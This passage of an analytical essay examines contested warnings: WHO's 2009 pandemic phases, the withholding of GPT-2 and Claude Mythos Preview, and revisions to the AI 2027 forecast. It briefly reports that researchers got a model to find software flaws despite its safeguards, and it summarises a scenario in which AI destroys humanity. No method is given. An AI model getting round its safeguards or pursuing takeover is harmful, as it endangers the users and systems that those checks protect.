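WHO's scale had a narrower purpose than the colours. It tracked how far a new influenza virus had spread, so that countries would know which part of their pandemic plans to use. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee, sets out the version in force in 2009:

| Phase | State of the virus | Main action |
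|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus known to infect people | Planning |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Planning |
| 3 | Scattered human cases or small clusters | Planning |
| 4 | Spreads between people well enough to sustain community outbreaks | Rapid containment at the source |
| 5 | Sustained outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Pandemic response in affected countries |
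| 6 | Also in a country of another region | Pandemic response in affected countries |

The phases in the table do not take severity into account. A virus that gave half the world a cold would reach phase 6 even though the illness was mild, and a virus that could not spread between people would stay at phase 3 even if it killed most of those it infected. The bird flu virus H5N1, which planners had feared for a decade, was close to the second case. It had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person.

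H1N1, or "swine flu", arrived in April 2009. It spread easily and made most people only mildly ill. On April 25 WHO declared an international emergency but kept the phase at 3. It moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 on April 29. By June 9, 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 confirmed cases, and on June 11 WHO declared phase 6, a pandemic.

WHO officials knew that people would misread the phase number. Two days before WHO declared phase 6, Keiji Fukuda, who led the response, told reporters that it would mean wider spread, not more serious illness, but conceded that people would expect a higher phase to mean more concern. On June 11 the Director-General, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic's severity as "moderate". WHO had not defined that word, and it used such terms both for one patient's illness and for the pandemic as a whole.

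Severity was hard to judge at that stage. Among 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. But Mexico was admitting all cases early in the outbreak to slow the spread, so its hospital figures were difficult to compare with those from other countries.

### The disputed definition

The dispute began with a page on WHO's website. Until May 4, 2009, the page described an influenza pandemic as bringing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That day WHO removed the phrase without noting the change, and the next day it added that pandemics can be mild or severe. WHO explained that the old wording described a pandemic of H5N1 and that its web manager had been correcting a confusion. Critics concluded that WHO had taken severity out of the definition so that it could declare a pandemic.

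WHO's review committee compared the agency's guidance from 1999, 2005 and 2009. It found that severity had never been an explicit requirement, and that WHO could reasonably say it had not changed the definition. This is a little generous, because the 1999 text made a declaration depend partly on signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 text described phase 6 by transmission alone and kept severity only as a factor in choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5. WHO therefore did drop a condition about severity, but it did so in 2005, four years before H1N1 appeared.

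WHO had also been preparing the 2009 guidance since 2007 and had invited public comments on a draft in late 2008. By bad luck, it posted the final version on April 25, 2009, the day it declared the emergency.

H1N1 might have met the 1999 condition anyway. In the United States, 87% of the people it killed were under 65. The risk of death was seven times higher for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults than in an ordinary influenza season.

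### The accusation of a false pandemic

Some governments had vaccine contracts that would take effect when WHO declared phase 6, so manufacturers stood to gain from the declaration. From July 2009, critics accused WHO of hurrying to phase 6 for the manufacturers' benefit. WHO published its first reply in December 2009, almost five months after the accusation, and by January 2010 critics were calling the pandemic "fake". WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Five of those advisers and one expert who assisted them had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO considered none serious enough to exclude anyone.

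The review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that commercial interests had influenced any decision. It concluded that WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. WHO convened the committee, which could cast doubt on its independence, but its members read internal documents and took evidence in open session from critics as well as officials. They criticised the agency for the unexplained web edit, the secrecy about advisers, the slow replies and the decision to stop routine press conferences after phase 6, when people most needed an explanation.

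The 2009 pandemic alert was correct as a warning of worldwide spread, since more than 214 countries and territories confirmed cases. But many people understood it as a warning of mass death, and in that sense it was a false alarm. In August 2009 advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times the number later estimated.

Critics went further and argued that the virus had been milder than ordinary influenza, citing WHO's count of about 16,000 deaths worldwide by February 2010. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* explains that the comparison fails because the 16,000 were only laboratory-confirmed deaths, a small part of the total, whereas the figures for earlier pandemics are statistical estimates of all the extra deaths. The claim has persisted. *Is England facing an opioid epidemic?* repeats in passing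 that the 2009 virus killed fewer people than an average influenza season.

The committee recommended fewer phases (perhaps just baseline, alert and pandemic) and a separate measure of severity with numerical definitions for words such as "moderate". In 2013 WHO cut the scale to four phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and told countries to act on their own risk assessments instead of the global phase.

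### Evidence about later behaviour

Polls offer little support for the common belief that the US colour scale taught the public to ignore warnings. The share of Americans who thought an attack very likely within a few months rose by 7 points in June 2002, by 15 in February 2003 and by 7 between April and the summer of 2004. The causes of these rises differed too much for the figures to show growing fatigue. In polls reviewed by the Cato Institute, concern about terrorism in people's own communities was, if anything, slightly higher in 2011 than it had often been before. The polls measured worry rather than behaviour, however, so people may have stopped paying attention to the colours while remaining afraid of terrorism.

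Governments could have had leftover pandemic vaccine in 2009 and 2010 even if nobody's trust had changed. Much of the vaccine arrived after public interest had faded, and tests had shown that one dose was usually enough where planners had expected to need two. The unused doses, which commentators sometimes cite, are therefore weak support for the usual claim that the "fake" pandemic made people refuse later vaccines.

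*The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations* reviews qualitative research on how people regarded the vaccine. Such research can record the reasons people give, but it cannot show how many of them later refused a different vaccine or whether the phase 6 declaration was the cause. Critics had also said that the swine flu vaccine exposed millions of healthy people to unknown side effects, so someone who refused a vaccine in 2011 might have been worried about its safety, which is not a cry-wolf effect. The claim that the declaration led people to refuse later vaccines is plausible but unproven without vaccination records for the same people before and after 2009, along with their opinions of both the vaccine and the warning.

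### Two different failures

Both scales had more levels than distinct actions. WHO recommended planning in each of its first three phases and the same response in its last two. In the US, the public received much the same advice at yellow as at orange. The terrorism-alert review and the influenza review each suggested three levels.

The two scales failed in different ways, and the remedy for one would not have helped the other. US officials were reluctant to lower the colour level, a problem that an expiry date addresses. WHO changed its phases quickly at first and followed published criteria. An expiry date would only have made it keep renewing phase 6 for 14 months while the virus was still spreading. WHO needed to announce a separate severity rating alongside the phase, so that people did not have to infer severity from the phase.

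The reviewers' criticisms suggest that the unannounced edit damaged WHO's credibility more than the definition did. WHO had a defensible account of how its wording had developed over ten years, but few people were inclined to believe it after finding that WHO had changed the wording during an emergency without marking the change. AI companies that reword their risk levels while using them are open to the same suspicion. WHO began to track and date every revision of its web pages in May 2009, the same month as the edit.

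## AI models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced a powerful AI model and withheld it from the public for fear of misuse. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which writes text. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full nine months after announcing it, without visible harm, and some critics of Anthropic cite that as a reason to doubt its warning about Mythos Preview.

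### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

GPT-2 continues a given text, sometimes convincingly for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release a much smaller version and withhold the full one because of "concerns about malicious applications". The post listed four kinds of misuse OpenAI could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It didn't estimate how likely these were or when they might happen. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months.

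OpenAI's GPT-2 post does not contain the words "too dangerous". In November 2019, The Verge ran the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous*. In 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if OpenAI had written it. The shortened warning left out the company's doubts and became an unqualified claim, which any later release would seem to contradict.

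Many researchers disliked the announcement from the start, and some accused OpenAI of marketing before anyone could know whether the warning was right. The next day, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the academic reaction was largely negative, and that some saw no reason for the secrecy except media attention. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher quoted by Packt Hub, called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI", since withholding good work made it look more impressive and let the company talk about saving the world.

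### The staged release and the search for misuse

OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 during 2019, each with more parameters than the last. Parameters are the values that a model learns in training.

| Release | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning or findings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions might be misused |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many groups could already build something similar |
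| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far"; only slightly more convincing than the August version |

The staged release was a revision of OpenAI's February plan. In its February post, OpenAI had promised only a discussion, and MIT Technology Review describes the company as changing its position in May. OpenAI added the new plan to the original post under a dated heading, so readers could see both. In the company's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write that OpenAI adopted a staged release instead of publishing the full model in February, which makes the plan sound older than it was.

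Solaiman and colleagues had watched online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Media attention seemed to have prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. They concluded that threats from less skilled actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought", though they could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals. OpenAI's partners did show that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

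OpenAI continued to monitor misuse after GPT-2's full release. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor, reported fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts had also seen no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 listed imaginable misuses but gave no date, so the passage of time alone cannot prove it wrong. If it is read as a forecast that people would soon misuse GPT-2 on a large scale, it was a false alarm as far as anyone could observe. OpenAI's caution cannot explain the lack of observed large-scale misuse after November 2019, because anyone could download the full model by then. The press's version of the warning was the least accurate, because OpenAI released the model it had supposedly called too dangerous and found no serious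 harm.

### The Mythos warning and its evidence

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other models to gain such abilities before long, and warned that the consequences "could be severe".

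Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic could point to flaws that the model had already found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 27-year-old bug it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also asked the model to write exploits (working attacks) for flaws already found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

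More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, which acts as a fingerprint of a document it was keeping secret. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This is a good way to make a confidential warning possible to assess later, though a match proves only that the document existed in April and doesn't show that the flaw it describes matters.

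Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic estimated from this that the model had found over a thousand critical flaws. That is a large extrapolation, and the reviewed bugs may not be typical, because the company sent reviewers the ones that looked most severe. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the model's 244-page technical document gave no count of vulnerabilities and no false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues did report finding no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, where an automatic tool confirms memory errors.

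### The case against the warning

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the missing evidence. *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes her calling the announcement a "marketing post with purposely vague language" and asking whether Anthropic wanted investment without scrutiny. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was milder at first. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he said the danger was probably smaller than claimed but praised the company's restraint. He also quoted a friend's view that outsiders cannot separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Both took this as an argument for government oversight.

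In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport based his argument on earlier security research and did not mention GPT-2. He pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown flaws, and that the score on one cybersecurity benchmark had risen only from 66.6% to 83.1%. He called this solid incremental progress. But the failure rate on that benchmark roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

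Newport also cited tests in which small, cheap models found the same flaws as Mythos. But as a reader pointed out in a comment under his essay, the company behind the tests had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole program.

Newport would almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. That rule is sensible for deciding what to believe but worse for deciding whether to take precautions, because a bank can update its software cheaply while experts are still debating the claims.

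### Outside tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access to the model, supplied some of the verification that Newport wanted. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May, a newer version was finishing that simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10.

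The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-protected systems. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared attacking such networks to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The tests are much stronger evidence for Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities than for its claim about how severe the consequences might be.

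### More recorded flaws, but a steady share exploited

Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. By mid-2026, new entries were running more than 46% above the forecast for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The forecasters attributed the excess to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how people report flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the count above 100,000 by mid-November.

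Very little of this surge came from Mythos, though defenders of the Mythos warning can cite it as evidence that AI has changed security. The security firm VulnCheck found the first evidence of real-world exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of those recorded, which implies a total of about 35,000. It also says Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVE entries, or about 0.4% of the half-year's total. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI tools of any kind. Either many reports don't mention the tool that found the flaw, or AI's part in the surge is smaller than the forecasters think.

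The share of flaws that attackers exploit has not risen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and it was still near 1.4% in November. The share was 1.3% among flaws attributed to AI, and attackers had exploited one of the 126 from Glasswing. VulnCheck presents these figures to counter alarming headlines.

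These figures fairly counter the idea that every new flaw leads to an attack. But if the number of recorded flaws doubles while the exploited share falls from 1.9% to 1.4%, attackers are still using about 47% more flaws than before (2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.9). The figures also cannot show whether Anthropic's warning was right, because it concerned what would happen once attackers had such a model, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview mainly to defenders.

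### The June release and why it looked like a retraction

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, only to approved organisations.

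Anthropic's stated reason was that its safeguards had become strong enough. It had written in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. In June it reminded readers of this and repeated that such models "present significant risks". The company had not withdrawn its warning, and the public still could not use the hacking abilities it had warned about.

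In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus nevertheless treated the release as proof of a trick and summed up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had helped write the 2019 GPT-2 post. He also remarked that two months had passed and the world had not ended, which is weak evidence because Anthropic had restricted the model during that time. He mentioned the new safeguards only as something the company had "tacked" on.

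His reading is understandable, because people remember a release better than the reasons for it. Someone who remembers only that a company called its model too dangerous, and then sees the company sell it, will conclude that the danger was never real or that the company stopped caring. But a company may release a withheld model because it now thinks the danger is smaller, because safeguards contain it, or because rivals have caught up and withholding the model no longer helps. OpenAI released GPT-2 partly because it thought the danger was smaller and partly because rivals had caught up. Anthropic's reason was the safeguards, which implies no change in its estimate of what the model could do without them.

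The timing of the release suggested another motive. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Anthropic had stated its condition for release in April, a real advantage over OpenAI, which had stated none. But the condition included no measurable standard, and Anthropic itself decided when the condition was met. A suspicious reader could accept that the company had kept its word and still think the condition was convenient for it.

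### Selling the thing one warns about

In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compares Anthropic to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc." A warning about a product's power also advertises it. In *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’*, Small (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using safety warnings to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the company.

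A motive weakens a warning even if the warner has never been wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in five is truly dangerous. A neutral expert warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 20% to 69%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

A company that profits from alarm might warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. Its warning raises the probability only to 27%:

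(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Past false alarms lower trust in the same way, except that readers learn the 60% figure from experience instead of guessing it from the company's incentives. Readers had both reasons to doubt Anthropic's warning. Past error is the weaker reason, because a different company's mistaken fear about fake news in 2019 is little evidence of whether a 2026 model can break into software. Some staff worked at both companies, which makes the earlier mistake only slightly more relevant.

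Better evidence from someone with nothing to sell can overcome either discount. If an independent test is ten times as likely to produce a certain result for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, that result raises the 27% probability to about 79%. A warning is also more credible when the person or company issuing it gives something up. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and committed up to $100 million in free usage, although the publicity may have been worth more. The critics have shown a motive for exaggeration but have not shown that anyone exaggerated deliberately.

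### What governments, banks and maintainers did

People who had to decide whether to act were much less dismissive than the commentators. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting to make sure they were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders that Friday and that the Bank of England planned similar talks. German banks consulted the authorities the following week.

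These meetings show that officials had not learned from GPT-2 to ignore such warnings, but the meetings are modest evidence of compliance. A meeting takes little effort, many of the American executives were already in Washington, and nobody has published what the banks changed afterwards. Anthropic had also briefed US officials before the announcement, so those officials were not relying on its public statements alone.

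In June the US government restricted Anthropic's models more than the company wanted. Three days after the release of Fable 5, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's warning in April had alarmed officials, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that they were now overreacting, since other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after the company trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so it may have had motives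 besides fear of the model. But it would have had little reason to restrict the models on security grounds if it had considered the April warning mere marketing.

Software maintainers, who look after a program's code, had their own evidence. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that months of worthless AI-written bug reports had suddenly given way to good ones about a month before he spoke. The Decoder also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl and was spending hours a day on such reports. Unlike LeClerc's road-salting students, these maintainers evidently regained their trust after a bad start, probably because they can check each report against the code.

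Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that in November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Doubt about the warning probably doesn't explain the backlog. Carlini and colleagues had people check the most serious reports before sending them, partly to avoid swamping maintainers, and each repair still takes a maintainer's time.

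## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story, with dates, about how AI might develop over the next few years. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI system to help build the next. In March 2027 OpenBrain has AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. Over the rest of the year its systems become superintelligent. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI destroys humanity, and in the other, a slowdown leads to something more hopeful.

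Nine months later, newspapers reported that the lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had delayed his forecast date for the end of humanity. He had moved his dates later, but by much less than some of the reports implied, and by April 2026 he was moving them earlier again.

### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, was 2028. The two differ because AGI could come only a year or two earlier than expected but could easily come decades later. Some invented figures show how this works:

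| | 2025–26 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives | 15% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 35%, spread over many years |
| Running total | 15% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 100% |

AI 2027 treats 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%, so he thought it probably wouldn't arrive by then.

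*Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on a co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disclosed that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still the year he thought most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". His co-authors had later medians, and the post suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

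### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have left the fullest record of their forecast revisions. The table uses *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by their research group, the AI Futures Project, and the group's later updates. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research staff.

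| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
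| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

(The April 2026 dates for AGI come from subtracting the year and a half by which the authors said their medians had moved.)

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Both had changed their forecasts by far more before that. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of around 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

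AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the direction of the revisions by moving the forecast date earlier. It relied mainly on a measure from METR, an independent evaluation group, of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Kokotajlo now estimated that this length doubled every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also cut the task length he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months each, this judgement alone moves the date about six months earlier, a third of the total change.

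In August the group introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an automated coder around May 2028. A present speed-up of only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, would move the date to the spring of 2030.

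The August post also slightly changed what was being forecast. Until then, it had been unclear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. AI Futures Project announced that all its forecasts would now assume development as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that dates from before and after August are not strictly comparable.

### How the press reported the delay

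The move to later dates became news in January 2026, after the group published a new forecasting model. The Guardian's story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "leading AI doomsayer", and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) referred to a "doomer scenario". Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by saying he had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive a month before that date, and superintelligence does not yet exist.

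The authors replied with a list of errors and named the outlets that had made each one:

| Error | Outlets named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a different kind of figure, such as a new median | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Presenting the new website's default dates, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

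The second error can make a forecast seem to have changed when nobody has changed their mind. In the invented figures above, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2028, so a reporter who compares one with the other would wrongly conclude that AGI is now expected a year later.

These mistakes led to the claim that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2034. In January, Inc reported 2034 as his date for superintelligence. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), on a small news site, still used the figure but reported it as his date for AGI. His median for AGI had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. By October he had twice moved his forecasts earlier, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought he was still moving them later.

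April's move to earlier dates seems to have attracted much less attention. The coverage that is easy to find comes from small AI-news sites: *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* and Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, which is labelled as AI-generated. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a fair count of headlines would need the same search for both periods and a rule for whether a reprinted Guardian story counts once or twice. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of the pattern in television coverage of US terrorism alerts, which gave more attention to raised alert levels than to lowered ones. A prominent pessimist backing down is probably a better news story than a government department lowering an alert.

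The next big revision did make news abroad. In November, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on a Chinese news portal, reported at length that a former OpenAI researcher had revised his forecast and now expected a superhuman AI researcher as early as the following year. A week later, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027. All three updates since January have moved the forecast earlier, whereas readers prone to the trend effect, who expect a revised forecast to keep moving the same way, would have expected more delays.

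### What the title did

The authors deserve part of the blame for the confusion. They knew when they published that the lead author's median was no longer 2027, and they kept the year partly for convenience. The scenario's front page had no note explaining the difference until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication. They also concede that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, which a reporter would have needed to make a correct comparison.

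A year is easier to remember and repeat than a probability distribution. Everyone who cites the scenario has to write "2027", but hardly anyone has to include a probability such as 40%. Once people treat the year as the forecast, an ordinary change in the median from 2028 to 2030 looks like a doomsday prediction being postponed. OpenAI's hedged statement about GPT-2 had lost its qualifications in a similar way, but journalists supplied the words "too dangerous", whereas AI 2027's authors chose the title themselves.

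Even readers who knew the subject well took the title *AI 2027* literally. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an imagined Christmas 2027 at which its writer gloated about having been right. A reply from the AI 2027 side said that the post seemed to be arguing that AGI would take longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that".

Still, AI 2027 uses dates and numbers to avoid the vagueness of most claims about the future, so it can be checked, unlike the open-ended warnings that critics complain about. The text could have kept every date without the year appearing in the title. It is also too early to call the forecast a false alarm, because 2027 has not begun, and Kokotajlo put the chance that the year would end without AGI at about 60%.

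### How accurate the scenario has been

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their measurable predictions with events and expressed actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. In February they put the overall figure at about 65%. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August their group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the score depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's figure to 75%, or to 84% using the median, though they thought this a worse measure. They also reported their errors. They had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

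The qualitative predictions are more striking but harder to score. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, lists several in its *AI 2027 Update* that resemble later events. In one, an AI becomes a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, which is close to Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview. The writer admits that nobody can measure how many details of a story came true. FutureSearch had been the most cautious contributor, expecting superhuman coders in 2032 because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. After a year of these parallels, the writer moved that date by only one year, to 2031.

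Other forecasters were mostly further off, and in the opposite direction from the one the January headlines implied. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were enormous:

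| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
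| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (AI 2027) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but he bases this on its authors' own figure of 70% to 90%, so the ranking is not an independent check. His revenue comparison is independent, and it shows that the scenario's revenue forecast was too low.

Although forecasters have underestimated the speed of some changes, Todd notes that most correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The worst errors in Todd's list concern 2026 and later, so forecasters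 may have judged the next year well but not allowed enough for acceleration after it.

### The November 2026 update

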